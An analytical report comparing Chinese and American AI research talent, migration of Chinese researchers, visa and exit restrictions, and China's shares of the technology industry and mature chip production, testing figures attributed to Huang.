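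Some researchers use professional profiles to count employees, including those who don't publish. The think tank interface uses data on 616 million people from Revelio Labs, which collects public profiles and job advertisements. The think tank separates AI researchers and engineers from software specialists and from people who only know how to use AI. This method should be better at finding engineers in industry but is probably worse at finding people in China, where fewer workers keep profiles on Western websites.

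The totals vary widely with the definition. Heymans, who founded a recruiting company, cites a figure of 220,520 "AI authors and inventors" in the United States, almost 16 times Digital Science's number of active researchers. He says this is the highest total in the world and ranks India second with 50,460. China could hardly have fewer than India, so the data behind his figure probably leave China out.

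The table compares the counts that have figures for both countries. The row without students is an estimate.

| Who is counted | China | United States | China for each 1 in the US | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People awarded a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, 2020 | 1.7 million | 500,000 | 3.4 | Most never work in AI |
| Active AI researchers (Digital Science) | 51,000 | 14,000 | 3.6 | Gives minor and major work equal weight |
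| The same, without students | 27,000 | 9,800 | 2.8 | Applies the general Western student share to the US |
| NeurIPS 2025 authors, by workplace (Carnegie Endowment) | 41% | 34% | 1.2 | Requires a full profile; too few people from industry |

China's lead is much smaller in the most selective group than in the others, so a large national total is weak evidence about the people who do the hardest work.

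### The very top

If the pattern continued upwards, the United States would still lead among the very best researchers, as it did in MacroPolo's count of people whose papers were selected for oral presentation at NeurIPS 2022.

That result is now dated, because many more NeurIPS authors work in China today and many who were students in 2022 have had time to do important work. KrASIA reports that one of the top papers at the latest conference was led by a researcher from the team behind Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. This shows that Chinese companies can reach that level, though one paper cannot show how a whole group has changed.

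Another way to identify top researchers is to count citations. The AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford University, looks at the 100 most cited AI papers of each year. In its 2026 edition, China (with Hong Kong) and the United States together account for most of the highly cited papers from 2024, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from a Japanese bank. This supports the view that the two countries are far ahead of the rest, but a combined total doesn't show which of them leads. Citations also take time to build up, so a list for 2024 gives little information about people who have become prominent since.

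China has probably gained among the very best researchers as well, but it is unclear whether it has caught up. This matters because a few exceptional people may contribute more to a frontier model than hundreds of ordinary conference authors.

### People who do not publish

A company that finds a better way to train a model has good reason to keep it secret, because a conference paper would show competitors the method. Someone can therefore spend years building frontier models without appearing in a study of NeurIPS authors.

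The list of leading workplaces shows how much this matters. In 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta were all in the top ten. In 2025 only Google remained, in seventh place, according to Segye Ilbo. OpenAI and Anthropic, both leading developers of frontier models, appear in neither list. This may be partly because they are smaller than Google, but a ranking that puts the University of Illinois above OpenAI is clearly not measuring frontier AI talent.

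Counting researchers who don't publish could change which country leads. The Carnegie results, scaled up to the whole conference, give China about 1,600 more NeurIPS authors than the United States. The two countries would be level if American companies employed about 1,600 more unpublished researchers of the same standard than Chinese companies did. This is plausible, given how much American laboratories spend on staff. The Council of Economic Advisers estimated that labour makes up 29–49% of the cost of developing a frontier model, which can exceed $100 million. However, Chinese companies also have unpublished researchers, who would offset some or all of the American ones.

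Some of these people would be hard to classify even if the studies found them. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, OpenAI has hired researchers straight from high school. These researchers have no undergraduate degree, so a study that uses the first degree to determine where people come from can't classify them.

Most of what is known about the teams at American laboratories comes from leaks and lists of contributors. Half of the first members of Meta's Superintelligence Labs, which the company set up to build its most advanced models, came from China, according to a leaked list reported by 凤凰网. The share seems much lower at OpenAI. The Economist examined the people credited with work on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese university.

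That 15% is less than half the figure for NeurIPS authors in the United States, 36% of whom took their first degree in China, even though "at least one degree" is the broader criterion. Lists of contributors may include many engineers and other staff who are not researchers, which would lower the share. OpenAI may also recruit from a different group of people than those who attend NeurIPS. Either way, published authors are a poor guide to the make-up of a particular laboratory.

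Huang told Patel that most researchers in "all of these AI labs" are Chinese. The evidence does not support this for OpenAI, and at Meta it supports a figure of half, for one group at one time. Counting Chinese degrees is an imperfect test, because it misses people who grew up in China and studied only abroad, as well as Americans of Chinese descent. But there would have to be a great many of them to raise 15% to a majority. Impressions are even less reliable. When OpenAI presented an image generator in April 2026, 凤凰网 reports, people on social media remarked that at least half of the young Asian researchers around its chief executive, Sam Altman, were ethnically Chinese. They were guessing at ancestry from a broadcast, and companies choose who appears on camera.

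The unpublished researchers at OpenAI and Meta mostly work in America, wherever they come from. If the same is true of most people missing from the conference studies, the studies overstate China's position in frontier AI.

### Patents

Huang has also said that 70% of AI patents come from China, which is plausible. Fortune (2026) reports that the latest AI Index again ranks China first in patents, and Ellis writes that China outpaces the United States tenfold on some measures of patenting and company research. If China had ten times as many AI patents as the United States, a 70% share would leave 7% for the United States and 23% for everyone else, which is believable. The exact share depends on whether one counts applications or granted patents, and whether "from China" refers to the patent office or the inventor.

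A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention in the country that granted it. Companies file where they expect to sell or face competitors, so a large home market leads to many patents. The number of patents also depends on the cost of filing and how easily the patent office approves applications. A new way of training large models counts the same as a slightly better camera for sorting parcels.

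Patents also share the main weakness of conference papers. An applicant has to disclose how the invention works, so a laboratory that wants to keep a training method secret has a reason not to patent it.

Model performance is a rough test of whether patents track frontier ability. Fortune reports that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% on Arena, which ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. That lead is small, and it was far larger in May 2023. But China has several times as many patents as the United States, so it should be well ahead if patents were a good measure of who can build the best models. Patents are better evidence that Chinese companies are putting AI into many products.

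## Are Chinese AI researchers staying, leaving or returning?

Most of the Chinese-origin researchers who were working in the United States in 2019 are still there. Younger researchers seem less likely to move there, and those who do seem more likely to return to China. The rise in China's retention rate is therefore probably due more to early-career researchers than to established ones leaving American laboratories.

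### A hundred researchers, six years later

Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 675 authors in MacroPolo's sample from NeurIPS 2019. Of these, 100 had a first degree from China and were at American institutions at the time. By late 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were at institutions in other countries.

Of the 87 who stayed, 41 work for companies, 40 are professors, and 6 are doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. More than half of the company employees work for one of seven very large firms, including Google, Meta and Nvidia. Three of the 87 started their own companies. Many moved from a university to a company during those six years, but few also changed country, although a job change is an easy time to do so.

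Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, was the lead author of widely cited papers as a doctoral student, working with some of the most influential people in the field. He founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has since raised more than $1 billion, and many American startups now build on its open-weight Kimi models. Yang counts as only one of the hundred people in the return rate, so the rate could understate how much the United States lost.

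A sample of 100 is large enough to support the main finding but not much detail. If these researchers are typical, the 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 93% for the share who stayed and about 5% to 18% for the share who went to China, which rules out a mass return. The sample does not show whether returns sped up towards the end of the period, and ten returnees are too few to show what sort of person goes back. The sample also includes no one who arrived after 2019.

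### The next generation

Sheehan and Zhuang suspect that more of China's best young researchers now never leave. Figures from Tsinghua give this some support. A careers official there told the Financial Times that about 20% of the university's engineering graduates now apply for American doctorates, down from about 50% before the pandemic, according to VietNamNet's *Lý do các nhà khoa học AI hàng đầu ồ ạt rời*. This is one person's estimate for one university, but few universities train more top AI researchers. The AI Index also reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, though that figure is not specific to China.

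Chinese AI researchers who go abroad seem to return more often than they used to. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from other countries, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025, according to an Economist analysis reported in The Business Times' *归国者*. A Chinese doctoral student at the University of Texas estimated that about 30% of the AI researchers around them go back, in a Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA.

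The 28% may be somewhat too high. American laboratories publish less than they did in 2019, so Chinese researchers who stayed in the United States and joined one may have dropped out of the NeurIPS samples. Those who became professors in China would still appear in the samples.

Reports of senior people returning to China have attracted more attention. Three headhunting firms told the Financial Times in April 2026 that they had helped more than 30 researchers move from the United States to China in the previous 12 months, compared with fewer than ten the year before. These numbers are small compared with the roughly 3,100 Chinese graduates at the conference who work in the United States, an estimate scaled up from about 1,250 in the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 sample. If those graduates moved to China at the average rate of Sheehan and Zhuang's group, about 50 would go each year.

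The three headhunting firms see only some of the moves, so the true number could be well above 50. But their business could also have grown because Chinese companies began to use headhunters more. Engineers also move in the other direction, with VietNamNet reporting that Meta recently hired AI engineers from Alibaba.

### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers?

Two studies from the Hoover Institution at Stanford University seem at first to contradict the finding that most Chinese researchers stay in America. Both start from a successful Chinese company, DeepSeek, whose reasoning model R1 startled investors in January 2025 by performing about as well as a leading OpenAI model. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the careers of everyone credited on the company's first five papers, using OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications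 that records authors' institutions. An update by the same two researchers, published in June 2026, adds two later papers.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At a US institution at some point | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Nearly 70% of the 49 researchers with American experience in the first study had gone back to work in China, according to Johnston and Zegart's summary. Of the 49, 31 had spent only one year in the United States. Nine had spent five years or more, and only three of those nine were still at American institutions. In the update, 70% of all the authors who had ever moved between countries ended up in China, and how long they had stayed in America did not predict whether they returned.

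These results are compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's because the samples differ. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people already in the United States and counted how many left. Zegart and Johnston started with people who had worked on a Chinese company's models, most of whom were bound to be in China.

Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers train in the United States and 900 of them stay. If DeepSeek hires 50 of the 100 who go home, a study of DeepSeek's authors will find that all 50 of its American-trained staff returned, although only 10% of the original group did. The 70% figure therefore applies only to DeepSeek and can't be used to estimate how many Chinese researchers in America go home.

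The share who never left China is more informative, because it shows that a company can build models close to the frontier with largely home-grown staff. But the core researchers are more international than the rest. Of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, only ten have purely Chinese careers on record.

OpenAlex is also a rough guide to careers. It can merge people with the same name, and it links DeepSeek's authors to some surprising American institutions, including a children's hospital, a fuel-cell manufacturer and several drug companies. Such mistakes would give foreign affiliations to people who never left China. But someone who took a master's degree abroad without publishing would probably appear never to have left.

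About a quarter of the people credited on the paper for DeepSeek's V3 model labelled data or worked in business and compliance rather than research. They may be less likely than researchers to have studied abroad.

### Money and responsibility

Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that China had very few opportunities to work at the forefront of AI five or ten years ago but now has many. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, gave the same reason.

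Pay has risen too. A postdoctoral researcher in Singapore described offers of 2–3 million yuan a year (about $280,000–420,000) for technical management posts at large Chinese companies, according to The Business Times. The most sought-after specialists can earn 20 million yuan ($2.8 million), according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up* reports that one robotics startup advertised an $18 million salary for a chief scientist.

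Reports differ on how this compares with American pay. The headhunters told the Financial Times that top researchers in China now earn more than their counterparts in Silicon Valley after tax and living costs. Skillen reports in *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* that Silicon Valley packages are often two or three times as large. Both could be true, since Skillen's comparison does not seem to allow for living costs. American companies probably still pay the very top researchers far more. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, speaks of salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

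Some returnees also get responsibilities that they might have waited years for in America, where many Chinese employees run into a "bamboo ceiling", according to Skillen. Wu Yonghui had been at Google for 17 years when ByteDance made him head of basic research at Seed, its main AI unit, in 2025. Later that year, Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI as chief AI scientist and put him in charge of its language models and the computing systems behind them. 이 describes both hires in *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 ‘귀환 가속’* and adds that robotics researchers want to be near Shenzhen's factories and parts suppliers.

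However, few Chinese employers can offer frontier work. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford to spend heavily on training general-purpose models. Much of the competition is for people already in China. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed in a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent.

### American visas and suspicion

The main American rule aimed at Chinese researchers is Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed on 29 May 2020. It bars Chinese graduate students and researchers, but not undergraduates, from entering on student or exchange visas if they have ties to organisations that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian research for military purposes.

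In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a much broader policy. TRT World's *Rubio says US will begin revoking visas for Chinese students* reported that the government would begin revoking Chinese students' visas, including those of students with ties to the Communist Party or in "critical fields", and would examine all future applications from China and Hong Kong more closely. The United States had 277,398 Chinese students in 2023–24. Nikkei Asia reported at the end of 2025 that revocations had begun for students with ties to the Chinese government.

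A third measure affects foreign students of every nationality. On 16 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued a final rule that limits student and exchange visas to four years, according to The Standard's *US to tighten visa regulations for foreign students, journalists* (2026). Previously, students could stay for as long as their course lasted. The rule also stops graduate students from changing their educational objectives and cuts the time they have to leave after finishing from 60 days to 30. It took effect on 15 September 2026, according to Truthout's *Trump Administration Is Reviving a Visa Rule That Could Disrupt Higher Education*. Since a doctorate takes about five years, most doctoral students will have to apply for an extension before they finish.

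The 2026 rule came too late to affect researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025, and Rubio's announcement can have affected few of them. If visa policy contributed to the changes already in the data, it did so mainly through the 2020 proclamation and the years of delay and uncertainty around it. Sheehan and Zhuang date that uncertainty from 2018, when talk of restrictions included a complete ban on Chinese students. The pandemic is a competing explanation, because the United States and China each closed their borders to most travellers from the other in early 2020. Even in late 2025, the number of daily flights between them was less than 30% of what it had been before the pandemic.

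Many Chinese scientists in the United States also feel that the government suspects them. Prosecutors brought prominent cases against Chinese researchers, and many of those cases failed. Sheehan and Zhuang report that in a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the government. "Caught in the Crossfire: Fears of Chinese-American Scientists" reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent, in which 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States.

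Researchers who think about leaving often don't, as the 87 who stayed suggest. But departures have risen across the sciences. 이 cites a Stanford count of scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States after beginning their careers there. The number rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and about two-thirds of the 2021 group went to mainland China or Hong Kong.

### China's limits on leaving

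China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state companies. It has now extended such limits to AI staff at private companies.

As an informal first step, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province advised leading AI researchers and executives in early 2025 not to visit the United States. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, the officials feared that travellers might reveal China's progress, or that US authorities might detain them as bargaining chips.

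Meta bought Manus, an AI startup that had moved from China to Singapore, for $2 billion. In March 2026 Chinese authorities called two of Manus's founders to Beijing, questioned them about the sale and barred them from leaving the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). China later ordered Meta to undo the purchase. The Business Times reports that regulators objected to the loss of 40 core technical staff as well as data.

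By May 2026, some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before any trip abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, regardless of rank, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In late September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need approval too, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the government seems to know how many people need approval.

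Two published sets of rules also limit departures from China. Regulations on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026, restrict sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. On 31 July the State Council, China's cabinet, issued new exit and entry rules, which DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation* (2026) describes as among the most significant in the field since 2013. They allow exit bans on people whom the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). They took effect on 15 September, the same day as the American limit on student visas.

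These limits should raise China's retention rate in the short run, because some people who want to leave cannot. They could lower it later, because ambitious engineers may go abroad before they are important enough for the list, and Chinese researchers in America may hesitate to go home if they might not be allowed to leave again. Walsh said that China had done a very good job of bringing people back, but that their returns might now be "one way journeys". According to The Business Times, Damien Ma told the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that incentives work much better than coercion.

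The limits can also hold back Chinese companies. MiroMind, a Chinese-backed AI company, had arranged for some of its researchers to work in Japan and Singapore so they could use computing power there. After the Manus affair, such arrangements became politically sensitive, and MiroMind's backer, Chen Tianqiao, stopped the company's Chinese and foreign operations from sharing code.

### Exclusion by visa

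The security case for American restrictions is that people carry knowledge across borders in their heads. Frontier laboratories keep their best methods secret, so a researcher who has worked in one may be the only way for a competitor to learn them. Few Chinese researchers need to be spies for this to matter. Someone can go home for a better job, entirely lawfully, and take years of experience along. Zegart and Johnston call the result a "one-way knowledge transfer", and they found that the DeepSeek authors with American affiliations had more citations than the rest. (Some of that difference could come from merged records, which combine the publications of several people.)

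Some of the people involved may also have military connections. The New York Times found that dozens of DeepSeek's researchers have or had ties to military laboratories or to seven universities close to the defence industry, according to Azizi Search's *DeepSeek LLM*, a copy of Wikipedia's article on DeepSeek. A visa officer has good reason to look closely at an applicant with that background. In KIOS's *How the Trump administration's new rules could affect international students* (2026), Jessica Vaughan of the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favours less immigration, argues that the government should be able to vet students again during their stay because circumstances change after they arrive. DHS also says the number of visitors has outgrown its capacity to monitor them.

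Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that nobody knows how many Chinese researchers engage in economic espionage, but that Chinese researchers do between a quarter and a third of American AI research, and he finds it hard to imagine that anything stolen could be worth as much. This is a strong argument against keeping out Chinese researchers in general. It is a weaker argument against refusing a few applicants with military ties, because that would preserve nearly all of the contribution.

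The trade-off depends heavily on how many people return. At the rates MacroPolo found in 2019 (88% stayed in the United States after graduate school and 10% went back to China), if the country had refused 100 Chinese-origin graduate students, it would have lost 88 researchers to stop 10 from taking American training home. For that to be worthwhile, each returnee would have had to do almost nine times as much harm as each person who stayed did good. If The Economist's 28% return rate applies to the United States today, and everyone else stays, the ratio is about 2.6 to one. The security case for refusing students is therefore stronger than it was, though restrictions and suspicion may be among the reasons more people go home.

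This calculation leaves out what the rejected applicants do instead, which matters most if the aim is to exclude China from frontier AI. Many of them will do AI research in China. They may learn less there than they would have in America, but more than half of DeepSeek's authors seem to have done their work without any foreign training.

Restrictions that drive out people who are already trained could help China more. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* summarises research on elite Chinese scientists in many fields. When local scientists worked with a returnee, the quality of their research, measured by citations, was about 15% higher three years later. Returnees may have chosen institutions that were already improving, which could explain part of the difference.

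Some of the people the United States turns away will go to Britain, Singapore or elsewhere. Those who stay in China may find it hard to leave later if they become important enough for Beijing's travel list.

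## How large is China's share of the world's technology industry?

China accounts for about a quarter of world output in the industries that rely most on research. If "the technology industry" means only electronics, software and IT services, China's share is about 16%. Huang's figure of about 40% is far above both and has no known published source. His figure of 60% for China's share of mainstream chips also looks too high, since the best available estimate is about a third.

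### What China produces

Value added, which leaves out bought-in inputs, is the fairest measure of production. The US National Science Board's *Production Patterns of Knowledge- and Technology-Intensive Industries* (2026) uses it for 13 industries that spend heavily on research and development (R&D). Ten are in manufacturing, including aircraft, cars, medicines and electronics. The other three are software publishing, IT services and scientific research. The 13 industries produced $11.7 trillion in value added in 2024, including $3.3 trillion in the United States and $2.9 trillion in China.

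The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, publishes a similar measure, *The Hamilton Index, 2026* (2026). The index uses 2022 data and covers ten "advanced" industries, including steel and other metals. ITIF warns that China's industrial growth threatens American power, so it has no obvious reason to understate China's share.

Another approach is to assign each company to the country where it is headquartered, wherever its factories are. Trelysa Long (2026), also of ITIF, did this for R&D spending in nine advanced sectors.

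| What is counted | Year | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value added in research-intensive industries | 2024 | 25% | 28% | National Science Board |
| The same, manufacturing only | 2024 | 31% | 21% | National Science Board |
| The same, services only | 2024 | 11% | 43% | National Science Board |
| Value added in electronics, software and IT services | 2024 | about 16% | about 40% | Estimate from National Science Board data |
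| Value added in chips and other electronic components | 2024 | 30% | 19% | National Science Board |
| Value added in advanced industries, including metals | 2022 | 25% | 22% | ITIF |
| Company R&D in advanced sectors, by headquarters | 2024 | 13% | 52% | Long |

Electronics, software and IT services together produced an estimated $4.4 trillion worldwide, with $1.8 trillion in the United States and $0.7 trillion in China, so 40% is about right for the American share of the technology industry in this narrower sense. For IT services, the estimate starts from their 32.3% share of the American $3.3 trillion, or about $1.07 trillion. That was 43.7% of the world's IT services, so the world total was about $2.4 trillion, and China's 9.9% of it was about $240 billion. The figures for software and electronics were calculated the same way.

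China is much stronger in goods than in services. It leads the world in six of the ten manufacturing industries that the National Science Board covers, including electronics, cars and machinery, but it has only 2.3% of world output in software publishing, compared with 75% for the United States. A definition of the technology industry that gives more weight to manufacturing therefore raises China's share. Including metals, China's largest advanced industry in the ITIF index, also raises its share. Without basic and fabricated metals, China's share of the index would fall from 25% to about 23%.

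Even 25% is a large share for a country with about 18% of the world economy. China's share of advanced industries has also grown very quickly, from only 3.5% in 1995, according to ITIF. But that growth may have slowed. In the National Science Board data, China's share of research-intensive manufacturing rose from 8% in 2002 to 33% in 2021, then fell to 31% in 2024. Its share of services has also fallen slightly since 2022. These shares are measured in current dollars, so a weaker yuan would lower them even if Chinese output stayed the same.

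### How one phone counts

The same product can give China a large share or a small one, depending on how it is measured. Suppose an American company designs a phone and sells it directly to a customer in Berlin for $800. It pays a Taiwanese-owned factory in China $400 for each phone. The factory spends $340 of that on imported chips, screens and other parts, and the remaining $60 covers wages and profit.

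| Measure | China's part of the phone |
|---|---|
| Exports | $400 |
| Value added | $60 |
| Sales by Chinese companies | $0 |
| Chinese demand | $0 |

The phone adds $400 to China's exports, even though workers and machines in China contributed $60, or 7.5% of the $800 the customer paid. If the customer lived in Shanghai, the phone would add $800 to Chinese demand and nothing to exports, but the value added in China would still be $60.

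Now suppose Chinese suppliers start making $140 worth of the parts, using $80 of imported materials. China's value added doubles to $120, because the suppliers add $60 of their own. Exports are still $400. Gross output, the total of what all factories sell, rises from $400 to $540 because it includes those parts twice, once when the suppliers sell them and again as part of the phone. A country can therefore take on more of the work without changing its share of exports, and its gross output can exceed the price of everything it ships.

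China leads world trade in high-technology manufactured goods, and American companies lead trade in knowledge-intensive services, according to the *Executive Summary* from NCSES, the American government's statistical agency for science and engineering. Export figures for goods include the value of every foreign chip inside a phone or computer assembled in China, so they probably overstate China's position more than any other measure here.

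### Can any definition reach 40%?

China's share comes close in a few individual industries. It produced 42% of the world's basic metals in 2022, according to ITIF, and the National Science Board puts its share of a group that includes railway equipment and military vehicles at 40%. Few people would call either one the technology industry.

Electrical equipment, such as motors, batteries and transformers, is a better candidate, but the two sources disagree widely on China's share. ITIF gives 38.5% for 2022, and the National Science Board gives 55% for 2024. Much of the gap probably arises because ITIF used data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the board used data from S&P Global, since China is unlikely to have gained 16 points in two years. The two sources agree much better on totals, but shares for a single industry may be wrong by many points.

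China's share of electronics *sales* could more easily reach 40%. China had 30% of the world's value added in electronics in 2024. If value added were 20% of factories' sales in China and 32% elsewhere, China would have 40% of world sales. Those two percentages are hypothetical, but Chinese factories may well rely more on bought-in parts, as the phone factory does. If Huang meant electronics sales, his 40% leaves out software and IT services, where the United States is strongest, and includes the value of American chips inside Chinese-made devices.

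Adjusting for the lower prices of many things in China would also raise its share. But raising it from 25% to 40% would require counting Chinese output double, which would be hard to justify for chips and phones because they sell for similar prices in most countries.

Huang may instead have meant that China accounts for 40% of world demand, but he also calls China the world's second-largest market. The largest market would then have at least 40% too, leaving at most 20% for everyone else. That is hard to believe because the European Union alone produces 18% of the world's research-intensive output, and Japan, India and South Korea are also large buyers. China's share of technology spending is therefore probably well below 40%.

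China's chip purchases are a less useful guide to its demand for technology, because many of those chips are exported again inside phones and computers. Even so, Yole Group, a French market research company, finds in *Semiconductor Industry 2025* that the United States has overtaken China as the largest buyer of chips, presumably because of spending on data centres.

China's share is smallest when measured by who owns the companies. American companies made 56% of the world's chip sales in 2024, according to Yole Group. Chinese companies made less than the remaining 44%, which also includes sales by Samsung and the large European and Japanese makers. American companies in Long's nine sectors spent $675 billion on R&D, and Chinese companies spent $165 billion. These dollar totals understate China's effort because engineers cost less there, and Long finds that China is catching up fast after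 adjusting for wages and the size of each economy. The totals also leave out small companies, because the ITIF (2026) scoreboard they come from covers only the 2,000 companies that spend the most.

Stock-market value would favour the United States too, since Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple and Alphabet are all American. But it is a poor measure of what a country can make, because it depends on what investors expect companies to earn and leaves out Huawei, which has no listed shares.

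Huang used the 40% figure for "the world's technology industry" as a whole, and for that it is too high by at least half. It could still be correct under a narrower definition.

### Does China make 60% of mainstream chips?

The industry usually calls a chip mature, or "mainstream", if its process is 28nm or larger, though some definitions start at 22nm. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate by the research company TrendForce that China produced 34% of the world's mature chips in 2024. It adds that China could produce more than 38% by 2030, if not sooner.

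TrendForce has underestimated China before. In 2023 it expected China's share of mature-process chip capacity to reach 33% in 2027, according to TechPowerUp's *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023). If its later figure of 34% measures the same thing, China passed that level three years early, though it is still far below 60%.

If China has 34% of mature capacity, busier factories alone could not raise its share of output to 60%. Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance* (2026) reports that factories worldwide used only 73% of their capacity in 2025. Even if China used all of its capacity, and the rest of the world used just enough to bring the average to 73%, China would make 47% of the output. Counting individual chips could also change the result, because a wafer (the round slice of silicon on which factories make chips)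 can hold a few large chips or thousands of small ones. For this difference alone to bring China's share to 60%, wafers in China would have to hold almost three times as many chips as wafers elsewhere.

More likely, Huang confused new production with all production. In April 2024 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that China would make about 60% of all *new* mature chips entering the market over the next few years (Lim, 2024, *China is poised to dominate the market for legacy chips*). She took the estimate from "China's own reporting", according to the Washington Examiner's *US fears China could make West dependent on ‘legacy’ chips*. Nothing directly connects her figure to Huang's, so this is only a guess. He could also have misremembered a Congressional Research Service figure, that 60% of the world's chip-making capacity is for mature chips.

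Raimondo's estimate fits what happened shortly before. From 2020 to 2023, China's share of the market for 28nm to 65nm chips rose from 18% to 31.5%, and world capacity for mature chips grew by 41.6%. If both figures apply to the same chips, then for every 100 units of world capacity in 2020, China had 18, and by 2023 it had 44.6 of 141.6. China therefore added 26.6 of the 41.6 new units, or 64%.

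If China added 60% of the world's new capacity, its share of the total would move towards 60% but would not reach it unless other countries closed factories. Without closures, China would have to add more than 60% of the new capacity. Starting from 34%, it would reach 60% if world capacity grew by 65% and all the new capacity were in China. That would take about 13 years at 4% growth a year, Yole Group's forecast for all chip-making capacity.

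### Factories in China and Chinese factories

Ownership makes Huang's figure still harder to defend. Some factories in China belong to foreign companies such as Texas Instruments, Samsung and the Taiwanese company TSMC. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security separates these foreign-owned factories from Chinese-owned contract manufacturers in its survey of mature chips. TrendForce's 34% seems to cover all mature chips made in China, whoever owns the factory. If foreign companies made a fifth of those chips, for example, Chinese companies would make only about 27% of the world's mature chips.

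Yole estimates that China had 21% of the world's chip-making capacity in 2024, but that Chinese companies accounted for only 5% of wafer demand, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Semiconductor Foundry Landscape to Transform by 2030*, which reprints its findings. Much of the extra capacity belongs to foreign companies or is open to any customer. The United States had 10% of capacity and 57% of demand, according to Evertiq's *Semiconductor foundry landscape to transform by 2030* (2025).

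Yole seems to assign wafer demand to the country where the company ordering the chips is based. When a Chinese phone maker uses a chip that an American company designed, the wafer counts as American demand. China can therefore account for only 5% of wafer demand and still be one of the two largest buyers of finished chips.

The table combines these estimates with two from TrendForce. Evertiq's *Taiwan’s foundry capacity share projected to decline to 41%* gives the one for 2023, and SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025) gives the other, a forecast for advanced chips in 2030.

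| What is counted | Year | China | Taiwan | United States | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of contract manufacturers | 2023 | 26% | 46% | 6% | TrendForce |
| All chip-making capacity | 2024 | 21% | 23% | 10% | Yole |
| Wafer demand | 2024 | 5% | 4% | 57% | Yole |
| Mature chips | 2024 | 34% | – | – | TrendForce |
| Advanced chips (forecast) | 2030 | 17% at most | 55% | 28% | TrendForce |

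The first two rows differ mainly over Taiwan, probably because Yole includes factories that make chips for their own company and TrendForce does not. Japan's figures support this explanation. Japan has many such factories, and its share of capacity is 2% in TrendForce's count and 13% in Yole's, as Notebookcheck's *China's foundry capacity set to hit 30 percent by 2030* reports. China has roughly a fifth to a quarter of capacity in both counts.

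If TrendForce is right about Taiwan and the United States, 17% is left for all other countries, including China, South Korea and Japan. TrendForce also counts chips made at 16nm or below as advanced, so some of this capacity would be too old for the best AI chips.

Yole forecasts that China will have about 30% of all capacity by 2031, a year later than it predicted in its previous edition. The Chinese government has aimed higher. Its last published sales target for its chip industry was 56% of the international market, the share American companies have now, and 80% of the domestic one, according to the US Trade Representative's *Notice of Action* (2025), which found China's methods unfair.

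China's share can be measured by what factories in China produce or by what Chinese companies control, and either measure can matter. A foreign-owned factory in China trains Chinese engineers, and Beijing could take control of it in a crisis. In normal times, however, its owner decides what to make and whether to install better machines. Production in China is the more useful measure for judging whether Western carmakers could lose their supply of chips, while Chinese companies' control is more useful for judging whether Huawei can get them.

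### The shares that matter for frontier AI

China's 25% share of the technology industry has little direct connection with frontier AI, because much of it is steel, cars and medicines. A country could double its output of all three without training a better AI model. Some narrower shares are more relevant.

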